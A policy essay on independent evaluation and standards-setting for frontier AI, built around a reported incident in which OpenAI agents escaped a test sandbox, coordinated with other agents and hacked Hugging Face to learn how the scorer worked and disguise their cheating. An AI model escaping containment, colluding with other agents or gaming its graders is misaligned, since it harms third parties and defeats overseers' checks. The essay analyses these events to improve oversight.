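Outside evaluators used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Its main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The behaviour arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final model couldn't have caught it.

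In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised evaluators "employee-like access" too, and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

The companies offered evaluators less freedom at first. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it removes confidential information but doesn't seek approval over the full text.

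AI companies have a legitimate interest in secrecy, since an evaluator could take trade secrets to a rival. But information about how a company trains and monitors a model may be both a trade secret and the best evidence of whether the model is safe.

By late November, the two companies had announced these arrangements:

| Developer | Evaluator | What the evaluator gets | Main limit or concern |
|---|---|---|---|
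| Anthropic | METR | Employee-like access, with publication of its risk assessments | Anthropic can withdraw from the arrangement |
| Anthropic | Accenture | A role as the first embedded evaluator, through its AI business, Faculty | Anthropic pays for the work and has other business with Accenture |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people inside the company for four months | Access only to agreed models, periods and employees |
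| OpenAI | METR | Records and versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers only that run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks on site to review internal alignment tests | Doesn't cover the rest of OpenAI's safety work |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough not to need Anthropic's fees, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. An open letter from evaluators had opposed significant commercial ties of this kind. Goodfire's independence is also open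 to question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Conversations with staff are restricted further. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues switched off a safety monitor for a weekend, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions.

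Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential. The right is valuable because it lets readers see where evidence is missing, though it doesn't show whether the missing evidence is harmless.

Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance, and no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

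Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, the firings give other employees a reason to be careful.

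An evaluator may hold back even without an order from the company. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack. Reuters reports that the visit grew from two days to six and that OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three trips, after the researchers noticed gaps. The researchers stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they said they were influenced, in drafting and editing the report, by the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents. This is direct evidence that dependence on access can affect what the public reads.

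Government testers can lose access too. Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute before release, which Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes as a first for a major model.

The obvious safeguard is a law requiring developers to provide access. Without one, Nguyen and colleagues propose a single multi-year agreement covering both funding and access, including access to unreleased systems, so that a developer couldn't quietly withdraw either. Even compulsory access has limits, as the FAA's ignorance of MCAS showed, so the law should also protect employees who speak to evaluators.

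### Seats on the committee

Two American antitrust cases show how companies can misuse a standards committee from the inside. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), Hydrolevel was a small company that had invented a new device to shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive at the dominant manufacturer was vice-chairman of the engineering society's boiler subcommittee. He and the chairman helped draft an inquiry about whether devices like Hydrolevel's met the society's safety code, and the chairman then answered it in a way that implied they didn't. The manufacturer's sales staff showed the answer to customers, and Hydrolevel eventually failed.

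The Supreme Court held the society liable by six votes to three, although its leaders hadn't approved the scheme and the society hadn't gained from it. The volunteers had appeared to act with the society's authority, and the Court reasoned that liability would encourage the society to supervise them. An AI standards body would face the same danger whenever a developer's employee interpreted a test for a rival's model.

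*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from a vote on the National Fire Protection Association's electrical code, which many states and cities adopt as law. A maker of plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, wanted the code to allow its product. Steel companies, including Allied Tube, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, and Allied Tube paid many of their expenses. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

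The steel companies hadn't broken the association's rules. They argued that they were in effect lobbying governments, which antitrust law protects. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two, because the association was a private body whose members had a financial interest in the result.

Both judgments came years after the damage. Standards organizations try to prevent such abuse by balancing their committees. Under the American National Standards Institute's rules, no interest group should normally hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards. This limit would stop developers from outvoting everyone else, but it depends on how members are classified. A professor with a large research grant from a developer might still count as an independent academic, so members should have to disclose their funding as well as their employer.

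### Permission to coordinate

Amodei wants Congress to relax antitrust law so that leading AI developers can coordinate on safety standards. Fladgate reports that his September proposal to slow frontier AI development included a narrow waiver for this purpose. Each company could then adopt a costly safeguard without losing business to a rival that didn't.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", in which frontier companies use common rules to keep competitors out.

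Amodei has a point about legal risk. Courts usually rule against agreements between competitors to limit what they sell, and a joint decision to delay new models could look like one. The case for a waiver is much weaker when developers only want to agree on how to test models, because courts normally weigh the benefits of such standards against any harm to competition.

Ferguson's concern fits the history of standards committees. Hydrolevel and Indian Head were small or excluded companies that used antitrust law to challenge their rivals, and a broad waiver would remove that remedy. Congress compromised on ordinary standards in 2004 by limiting an organization's liability to actual damages, instead of triple damages, if it notifies the government of its work. Its member companies don't get this protection. To qualify, the organization must also have a balance of interests, fair procedures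 and an appeals process. The planned authority run by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic might not qualify unless it opened its decisions to others.

A waiver for AI could cover the exchange of safety data and temporary delays that a public official has approved. It should exclude prices and decisions about which rivals may enter the market, and it should expire unless Congress renews it.

### CAISI's budget

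A public body avoids fees from developers but needs enough public money to do its job. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, put CAISI's budget at $15 million a year and judged it too small for systematic safety assessments. In November, the Associated Press put it at only $10 million. Sexton calls for at least $100 million, as do the think tank America First Policy Institute and an early draft of federal AI legislation.

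The smallest developer covered by ARI's plan would spend $100 million a year on training alone, between seven and ten times CAISI's budget. CAISI doesn't have to match that, because testing a model requires far less computing than building one. But it has to test models from several developers, keep up with new methods and hire from the same small group of experts as the developers do.

An underfunded evaluator becomes more dependent on the companies it evaluates. If CAISI can't afford to build its own tests, it has to rely on theirs, and it may accept restricted access because it couldn't use more. So a politician who wants a weak regulator can keep its budget small, which has much the same effect as reducing its legal powers.

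### Political interference in model releases

The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's newest models are an example of officials acting without a settled process. Sexton reports that the controls came after another company found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and warned administration officials who hadn't taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the controls without explaining what had made the model safe.

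Sexton argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities to Anthropic's model but was treated very differently, and asks whether the administration was punishing Anthropic after a dispute with the Department of War. He offers no proof of that motive, but his stronger point is that outsiders can't rule it out, because the government published neither its criteria nor its evidence. Officials who don't have to explain their decisions could block a safe model from a company they dislike or approve a dangerous one from a company they favor.

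Politicians can also influence a standards body through appointments and dismissals. A president can leave its top post empty, as happened at CAISI, or choose someone who opposes its work. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a fixed term probably wouldn't protect the head of a new federal regulator from dismissal.

### Protection from both sides

Making a standards body less dependent on one group often makes it more dependent on another. Moving an evaluator out of government makes it harder for a president to give it orders, but the evaluator then needs money and access from developers. A government agency doesn't need developers' fees, but the president and Congress control its leaders and budget.

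The levy protects the PCAOB from individual companies, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its spending. The SEC removed the board's chairman in 2021, and his permanent successor left in 2025, reportedly because the SEC's new chairman asked her to. The House of Representatives also voted that year to abolish the board, but the Senate dropped the plan.

Mixed boards, fixed terms and statutory funding each guard against different pressures:

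| Protection | What it helps to prevent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed board | Control by one company, industry or party | Members' interests change, or the board can't agree |
| Fixed, staggered terms | Replacement of the whole board at once | Someone with the power to dismiss members uses it, or leaves seats empty |
| Statutory funding | Threats to the budget every year | Legislators cut the formula, or the body's leaders refuse the money |

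FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber industry representatives. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which the public members' conflicts of interest change over time and pull the board away from public priorities. Annual disclosure would reveal some of these conflicts, and members who take on a conflict should have to leave.

Funding guaranteed by law can still be refused or cut. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its budget from the Federal Reserve, so Congress doesn't have to approve it every year. In February 2025, the acting director appointed by President Trump told the Federal Reserve that the bureau didn't need its next payment. Congress later cut the maximum the bureau could receive by almost half.

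Of statutory funding, fixed terms and a mixed board, statutory funding is probably the most useful for an AI standards body, because it reduces dependence on both developers and annual budgets. After *Slaughter*, fixed terms would protect a private body more than a federal agency. A mixed board is most useful when the body writes standards, because companies can then gain from a single vote.

None of these protections would stop a determined president and Congress, or a group of developers with enough political support, but publishing the body's assessments could make their interference easier to see. The law could require the body to publish its assessment of each model by a fixed date, with security details removed, before any official decides whether to restrict the model. An official who overruled the assessment would have to publish the reasons, and the assessment would name any developer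 that had refused access.

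## Making, revising and withdrawing rules at the pace of AI

An independent standards body is of little use if its rules are out of date when they take effect. METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of how soon that could happen. It measures the length of the software tasks that an AI agent can complete, based on how long they take humans. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that the horizon for tasks agents complete 50% of the time had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) both put the doubling time at roughly four months, the latter for tasks that agents complete 80% of the time.

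If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of *2^(T/d)* over *T* months:

| Doubling time | Growth during a six-month rule-making | Growth during a two-year rule-making |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 4.2-fold | About 300-fold |
| Four months | 2.8-fold | 64-fold |
| 196 days | 1.9-fold | 13-fold |

The range is wide, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it is unclear whether the newest models still follow the trend.

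A 64-fold increase in the horizon would not make AI 64 times as dangerous. The horizon doesn't measure whether a model tends to do harm, whether its safeguards work or how well potential victims can defend themselves. Danger can also rise suddenly, since a model may do no damage when it can carry out nine of the ten steps in an attack and a great deal once it can carry out all ten.

The trend is a better guide to how long a test will remain useful. Suppose the hardest tasks in a test take a human expert eight hours, and the best models have a horizon of two hours. If that horizon doubles every four months, models will be able to complete half of those tasks eight months from now, and the body will need a harder test.

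### How long rules take

Estimates of how long American agencies take to make a rule depend on the starting point. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) cites a study by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that a rule with large economic effects took about 2.5 years from its first appearance on the government's regulatory agenda, and almost four at the Environmental Protection Agency. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification?* measures from a later point, the first official notice, and finds a median of 401 days. It reports that 46% of rules took less than a year from proposal to completion and argues that a few very slow ones give a misleading impression.

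Cato's figure is more relevant when a statute has already told an agency what to regulate, and Public Citizen's when the agency first has to notice a problem and decide to act.

| Document | Time taken | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| American rule with large economic effects | About 2.5 years on average | Regulatory agenda to final rule |
| American rule in Cato's sample | 401 days (median) | First notice to final rule |
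| First European harmonised standard for AI | About 41 months | Request to official citation |
| European code of practice for general-purpose AI | About 10 months | Start of drafting to final text |
| First joint guidance from the international network of AI institutes | About two years | Creation of the network in 2024 to July 2026 |
| American guidance on AI agent incidents | 87 days | OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack to publication |

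The date for the network's guidance comes from the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's guidance and the American guidance are both voluntary, so the time they took to produce isn't directly comparable with the time needed for binding rules. Legislators like technical standards partly because they are easier to update than laws, as Hennessy and Mügge note, but that advantage begins only once a first version exists.

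### The life of a rule

Suppose a standards body wants developers to keep a model off the internet while they test its hacking skills, and to monitor the test as it runs. It starts by publishing a proposal, which lets outsiders find mistakes, although inspection details, like the questions in a test, may have to stay confidential.

Some American agencies consult the public before they draft a rule. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* found that economically significant rules with this extra stage took 4.4 years on average, twice as long as those without it. Legal Planet cautions that agencies may use the stage mostly for rules that are already complicated or contentious, so the stage may not cause all of the delay.

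The body then has to give its reasons and evidence. Caputo explains that courts can check whether an agency considered the whole record and gave its true reasons, even if judges can't tell whether its decision was correct. A legislature could check an AI standards body in the same way. Writing the explanation might take several weeks, and a reviewer with security clearance would have to read any evidence that the public can't see.

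Members who disagree with the proposal should be able to publish a dissent. If the body approves a cut-off by five votes to four, legislators should know that the experts were divided. A dissent adds little delay, but one that describes a way around the rule may also need a confidential section.

Public comment often takes 30 to 60 days, and the body then needs time to answer the comments. But Caputo points out that the people a decision affects may know things that the agency doesn't. For example, a company that hosts other people's software might ask how it would know if an escaped AI agent had entered its systems. Developers have little reason to raise that question.

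Before a major American rule takes effect, Congress normally gets 60 days to consider it and can pass a resolution to cancel it, which the president can veto. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon grows by about 40% during those 60 days. GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, found that the health department sometimes counted the 60 days from before official publication, which left Congress less time. If Congress cancels a rule, the agency can't issue substantially the same rule again without a new law. Canceling a badly written rule on isolation could therefore make a better one harder to adopt.

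A new test should have a trial period, perhaps three months, in which developers run it and report the results without penalties for failing. Outside laboratories can then repeat it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* notes that AI systems may behave differently under similar conditions. The laboratories would therefore have to compare failure rates over many runs, which takes longer than repeating a test once.

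Replication also makes a secret test less secret, since every laboratory that runs it sees the questions. A government could host the test and let outsiders submit models or check the scoring without taking copies of the questions. NIST launched a programme in July that tests models on data it withholds, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

Foreign institutes could do some of the replication, but politics can interrupt their access to models. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review. In October the British government said its institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

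A fixed review date makes the standards body re-examine a rule after adoption, even when nobody has complained. A capability test may need a review every three months, while the format of an incident report can go several years without one. Reviewing everything quarterly would leave the staff little time to develop new tests.

A developer that thinks the body misjudged its model should be able to appeal to people who didn't write the test. If an appeal suspended the rule, every developer would have a reason to file one. Keeping the rule in force and requiring a decision within, say, 30 days is safer, although a developer with a good case would lose a month of sales. Repealing a rule should require the same public steps as adopting one, so that the body can't quietly remove a protection it once had to justify.

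### The Hugging Face incident

A rule on isolation would have been relevant in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) states that OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment. But the agents could use an internal service for installing software that was able to reach the internet, and they exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to get online. They also used it to exchange messages with agents in other tests, which OpenAI had meant to run separately.

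OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company later concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The agents also lacked many of the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers' models. In tests after the incident, OpenAI's normal product settings could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

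Staff missed several chances to stop the agents. One team saw unauthorized messages and internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing, and agents soon found new ways out. Most of the attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

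The independent investigation covered much less of this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. But Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, explains in a summary that their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, and excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards. The public explanation of why the isolation failed therefore comes from OpenAI, with help from outside advisers it chose, including the security company CrowdStrike.

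Investigators found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and around 700 joined the attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the agents already had a way to produce the test's answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. In its own account, OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions, though it also describes the agents' interest in the scorer.

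A rule written in the first days might have focused on keeping the answers secret. By late August, these findings had made it clear that the rule should also protect the scorer and give agents a safe way to abandon an impossible task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

Government testers need the same standard. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access to imitate the tools an attacker would have. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned the tests. The institute resumed most of its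 work around 1 October.

### How soon three kinds of body could have acted

Mehta argues in *Out of Bounds* (2026) that the Hugging Face incident exposed deep flaws in the laboratories' security and in the rules that govern AI. An agency, a licensed verifier or an industry body could have responded, but the quickest response would not have applied most widely.

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) on 16 October, 87 days after OpenAI admitted its role. The guidance recommends limiting agents' internet access to an approved list where possible, monitoring them for unexpected activity and checking containment before a restart. The agencies built on earlier work. The White House had called for work on AI incidents in July 2025, and NIST had held a workshop with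 more than 400 participants in May 2026.

The guidance is voluntary. If an agency with the necessary powers had proposed a binding rule on 21 July 2026, the day of OpenAI's admission, and taken Cato's median of 401 days to finalise it, the rule would have been ready in late August 2027. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would have grown almost tenfold by then. An agency can skip the proposal and comment stages for "good cause", for example when they would be impracticable or contrary to the public interest. An agency that did so might have had a binding rule by October 2026.

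A licensed verifier could have added an isolation check to its own inspections within days or weeks, if its licence allowed it. The British institute's experience suggests that a thorough redesign takes longer, up to about two months. But the new check would have protected only the tests of that verifier's clients, and under the FRONTIER Act the verifier couldn't have ordered a developer to stop. The regulator would still have had to make the check a minimum requirement for every verifier.

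The industry's planned Standards Authority didn't exist yet. If it had, its founders could probably have agreed on a basic rule within one to three months, because Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had hacked real systems during tests. NERC's standard on physical security shows that an industry body can work this fast under a government deadline. Without a deadline, the members could have kept postponing any expensive requirement. OpenAI would also have been helping to write the rule while under investigation by Alabama's attorney general, so it would have had a strong interest in how the rule described reasonable precautions.

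None of these bodies could have prevented the break-in with a new rule, because they learned of the danger afterwards. OpenAI had its first warning more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and its 27 June alert came two weeks before the attack. If the law had required OpenAI to report such warnings, an official might have had time to order a pause, but hardly enough to write a standard. A duty to report near misses and a power to stop tests therefore have to be in place before an incident.

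OpenAI has since adopted a stopping rule of its own. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. A regulator could make such a rule compulsory, and it would stay useful even as the models changed. For restarts, the federal guidance similarly recommends checking whether the new controls would have caught the last incident. That check would help less against agents that find a different route, as OpenAI's did in July.

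### Fast rules that expire

A provisional rule lets a body act before it fully understands a danger, and an expiry date limits the harm if the rule is wrong. American workplace law has had such a procedure since 1970. If workers face a "grave danger", the Occupational Safety and Health Administration can issue an emergency standard without public comment. It is meant to adopt a permanent standard within six months.

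Courts have blocked or cut back most of the emergency standards from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) that employers challenged. In November 2021, OSHA told employers with at least 100 workers to require either vaccination against COVID-19 or regular testing. The Supreme Court blocked the rule in January 2022 because it thought Congress had given OSHA power over workplace dangers, not public health in general. An AI regulator would need clear emergency powers in its statute.

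Agencies can also use urgency to avoid scrutiny. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* examined major rules that agencies issued without a prior proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. It found that agencies asked for comments on a larger share of these rules than the 63% it reported in 2012. But a separate overview, also called *Federal Rulemaking*, notes that agencies don't always respond to comments on expedited rules. Once a rule is in force, an agency has less reason to reopen it.

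Even voluntary guidance can gain force this way. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* expects the October practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. Courts and insurers could then rely on a document that agencies wrote quickly, with feedback from a task group in NIST's own consortium. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complains that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Under the guidance, developers should notify companies whose systems an agent has compromised, but they don't have to. The document might have been clearer about victims' needs if more victims had seen a draft.

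Automatic expiry helps control this, but it can also remove good rules. In July 2023 Congress failed to renew a programme that made high-risk chemical plants protect themselves against terrorism, although nobody had shown that the programme was unnecessary. Federal inspectors lost their authority to enforce it. When renewal requires a vote in a divided legislature, opponents can end a rule by doing nothing.

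For AI, a provisional rule could lapse after six months unless the standards body had published its evidence, answered the main comments and voted again. The rule's survival would then depend on work the body can do itself. The body could extend the rule once, for another six months, if outside reviewers agreed that the danger continued. After a year, the body would need a permanent rule. To stop the body from reissuing an expired rule under a new name, the law could require new evidence for any similar emergency measure.

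Slower, permanent rules work better for duties that don't depend on a particular generation of models, such as reporting incidents. They also give developers a reason to spend money on secure facilities that will take years to pay off. Britain is starting informally. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute says it plans to work with companies on good practice that could later inform formal standards, and that it isn't seeking to impose requirements. This will produce useful guidance sooner, but companies can ignore any guidance they dislike.

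### Should it be harder to loosen a rule than to tighten it?

The case for making standards harder to loosen is that mistakes that leave them too loose may be permanent, and that developers will lobby harder than the public the standards protect.

American courts generally treat making a rule and withdrawing one alike. In 1981 the road safety regulator repealed a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court held in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that the agency had to justify the repeal just as it would a new rule, and that it had failed to explain why it didn't simply require airbags.

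There are good arguments for keeping this equal treatment in AI. Strict rules can also lead to deaths or leave people unprotected. The British government says that frontier AI helped it find and fix more than a thousand weaknesses in two pilot projects, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. If an unnecessary rule delays a model like that, such weaknesses stay open longer. Officials may also hesitate to adopt a strict rule if they know they can't easily undo it, which would slow the system in an emergency.

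It is often unclear whether a change makes a rule stricter or looser. When the British institute restricted internet access in its tests, it made them safer to run. But an agent without internet access may look less capable than it would be if a real attacker used it. If a law made rules harder to loosen, the institute would be unsure whether restoring some access counted as loosening.

It is therefore better to require the same evidence for permanent changes to tests and methods, whether they tighten or loosen the rules. Provisional tightening can start with less evidence because it ends automatically. A change that openly accepts a higher risk to the public is a value judgement, so it should require the legislature's approval.

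### Measuring a standards body's performance

A legislature can't judge an AI standards body by counting catastrophes. If the body passes 20 models and none causes a serious incident, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, because a body that failed 14% of the time would have a run of 20 successes about once in 20 attempts. More frequent events give earlier evidence:

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it could mislead |
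|---|---|---|
| Response time | Days from the first credible warning to a protective measure | The body may choose a late starting date |
| Coverage | Share of serious incidents that an existing standard already addressed | Vague standards appear to cover everything |
| Replication | Share of pass-or-fail results that an outside laboratory reproduces | Two laboratories can share the same mistake |
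| Useful life of tests | Share of current tests that still distinguish between leading models | Harder tests aren't always more relevant to danger |
| Use of emergency powers | Share of provisional rules that the body confirms, changes or lets lapse, and share of major comments it answers | A cautious body may avoid emergencies on paper |
| Access | Share of frontier models it examined before release, with enough time and information | Developers may offer plenty of access to harmless systems |

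The number of reported incidents is a poor target because it rises when reporting improves. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents defied users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results. If a regulator found 44 more next year, it might be doing its job better. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with access to the models and training data. A legislature could also use their findings to check whether a standard had failed or a developer had ignored it.

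The body could also publish forecasts, for example a 10% chance that a model will break out of its test environment within a year. One common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, so the body would score 0.81 if the model escaped and 0.01 if it didn't. Over many forecasts, a lower average means better judgement. Forecasts of near misses would provide enough cases to learn from within a few years, although skill at predicting them may not carry over to catastrophes.

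Someone outside the body should calculate these figures, because even a seemingly simple one like response time depends on the start date chosen. OpenAI's response to its own agents took less than a day counted from the alert on 19 July, but about eight weeks counted from late May, when a team first noticed them. The British government already uses a version of this measure for ordinary cybersecurity, where it says it has cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight.
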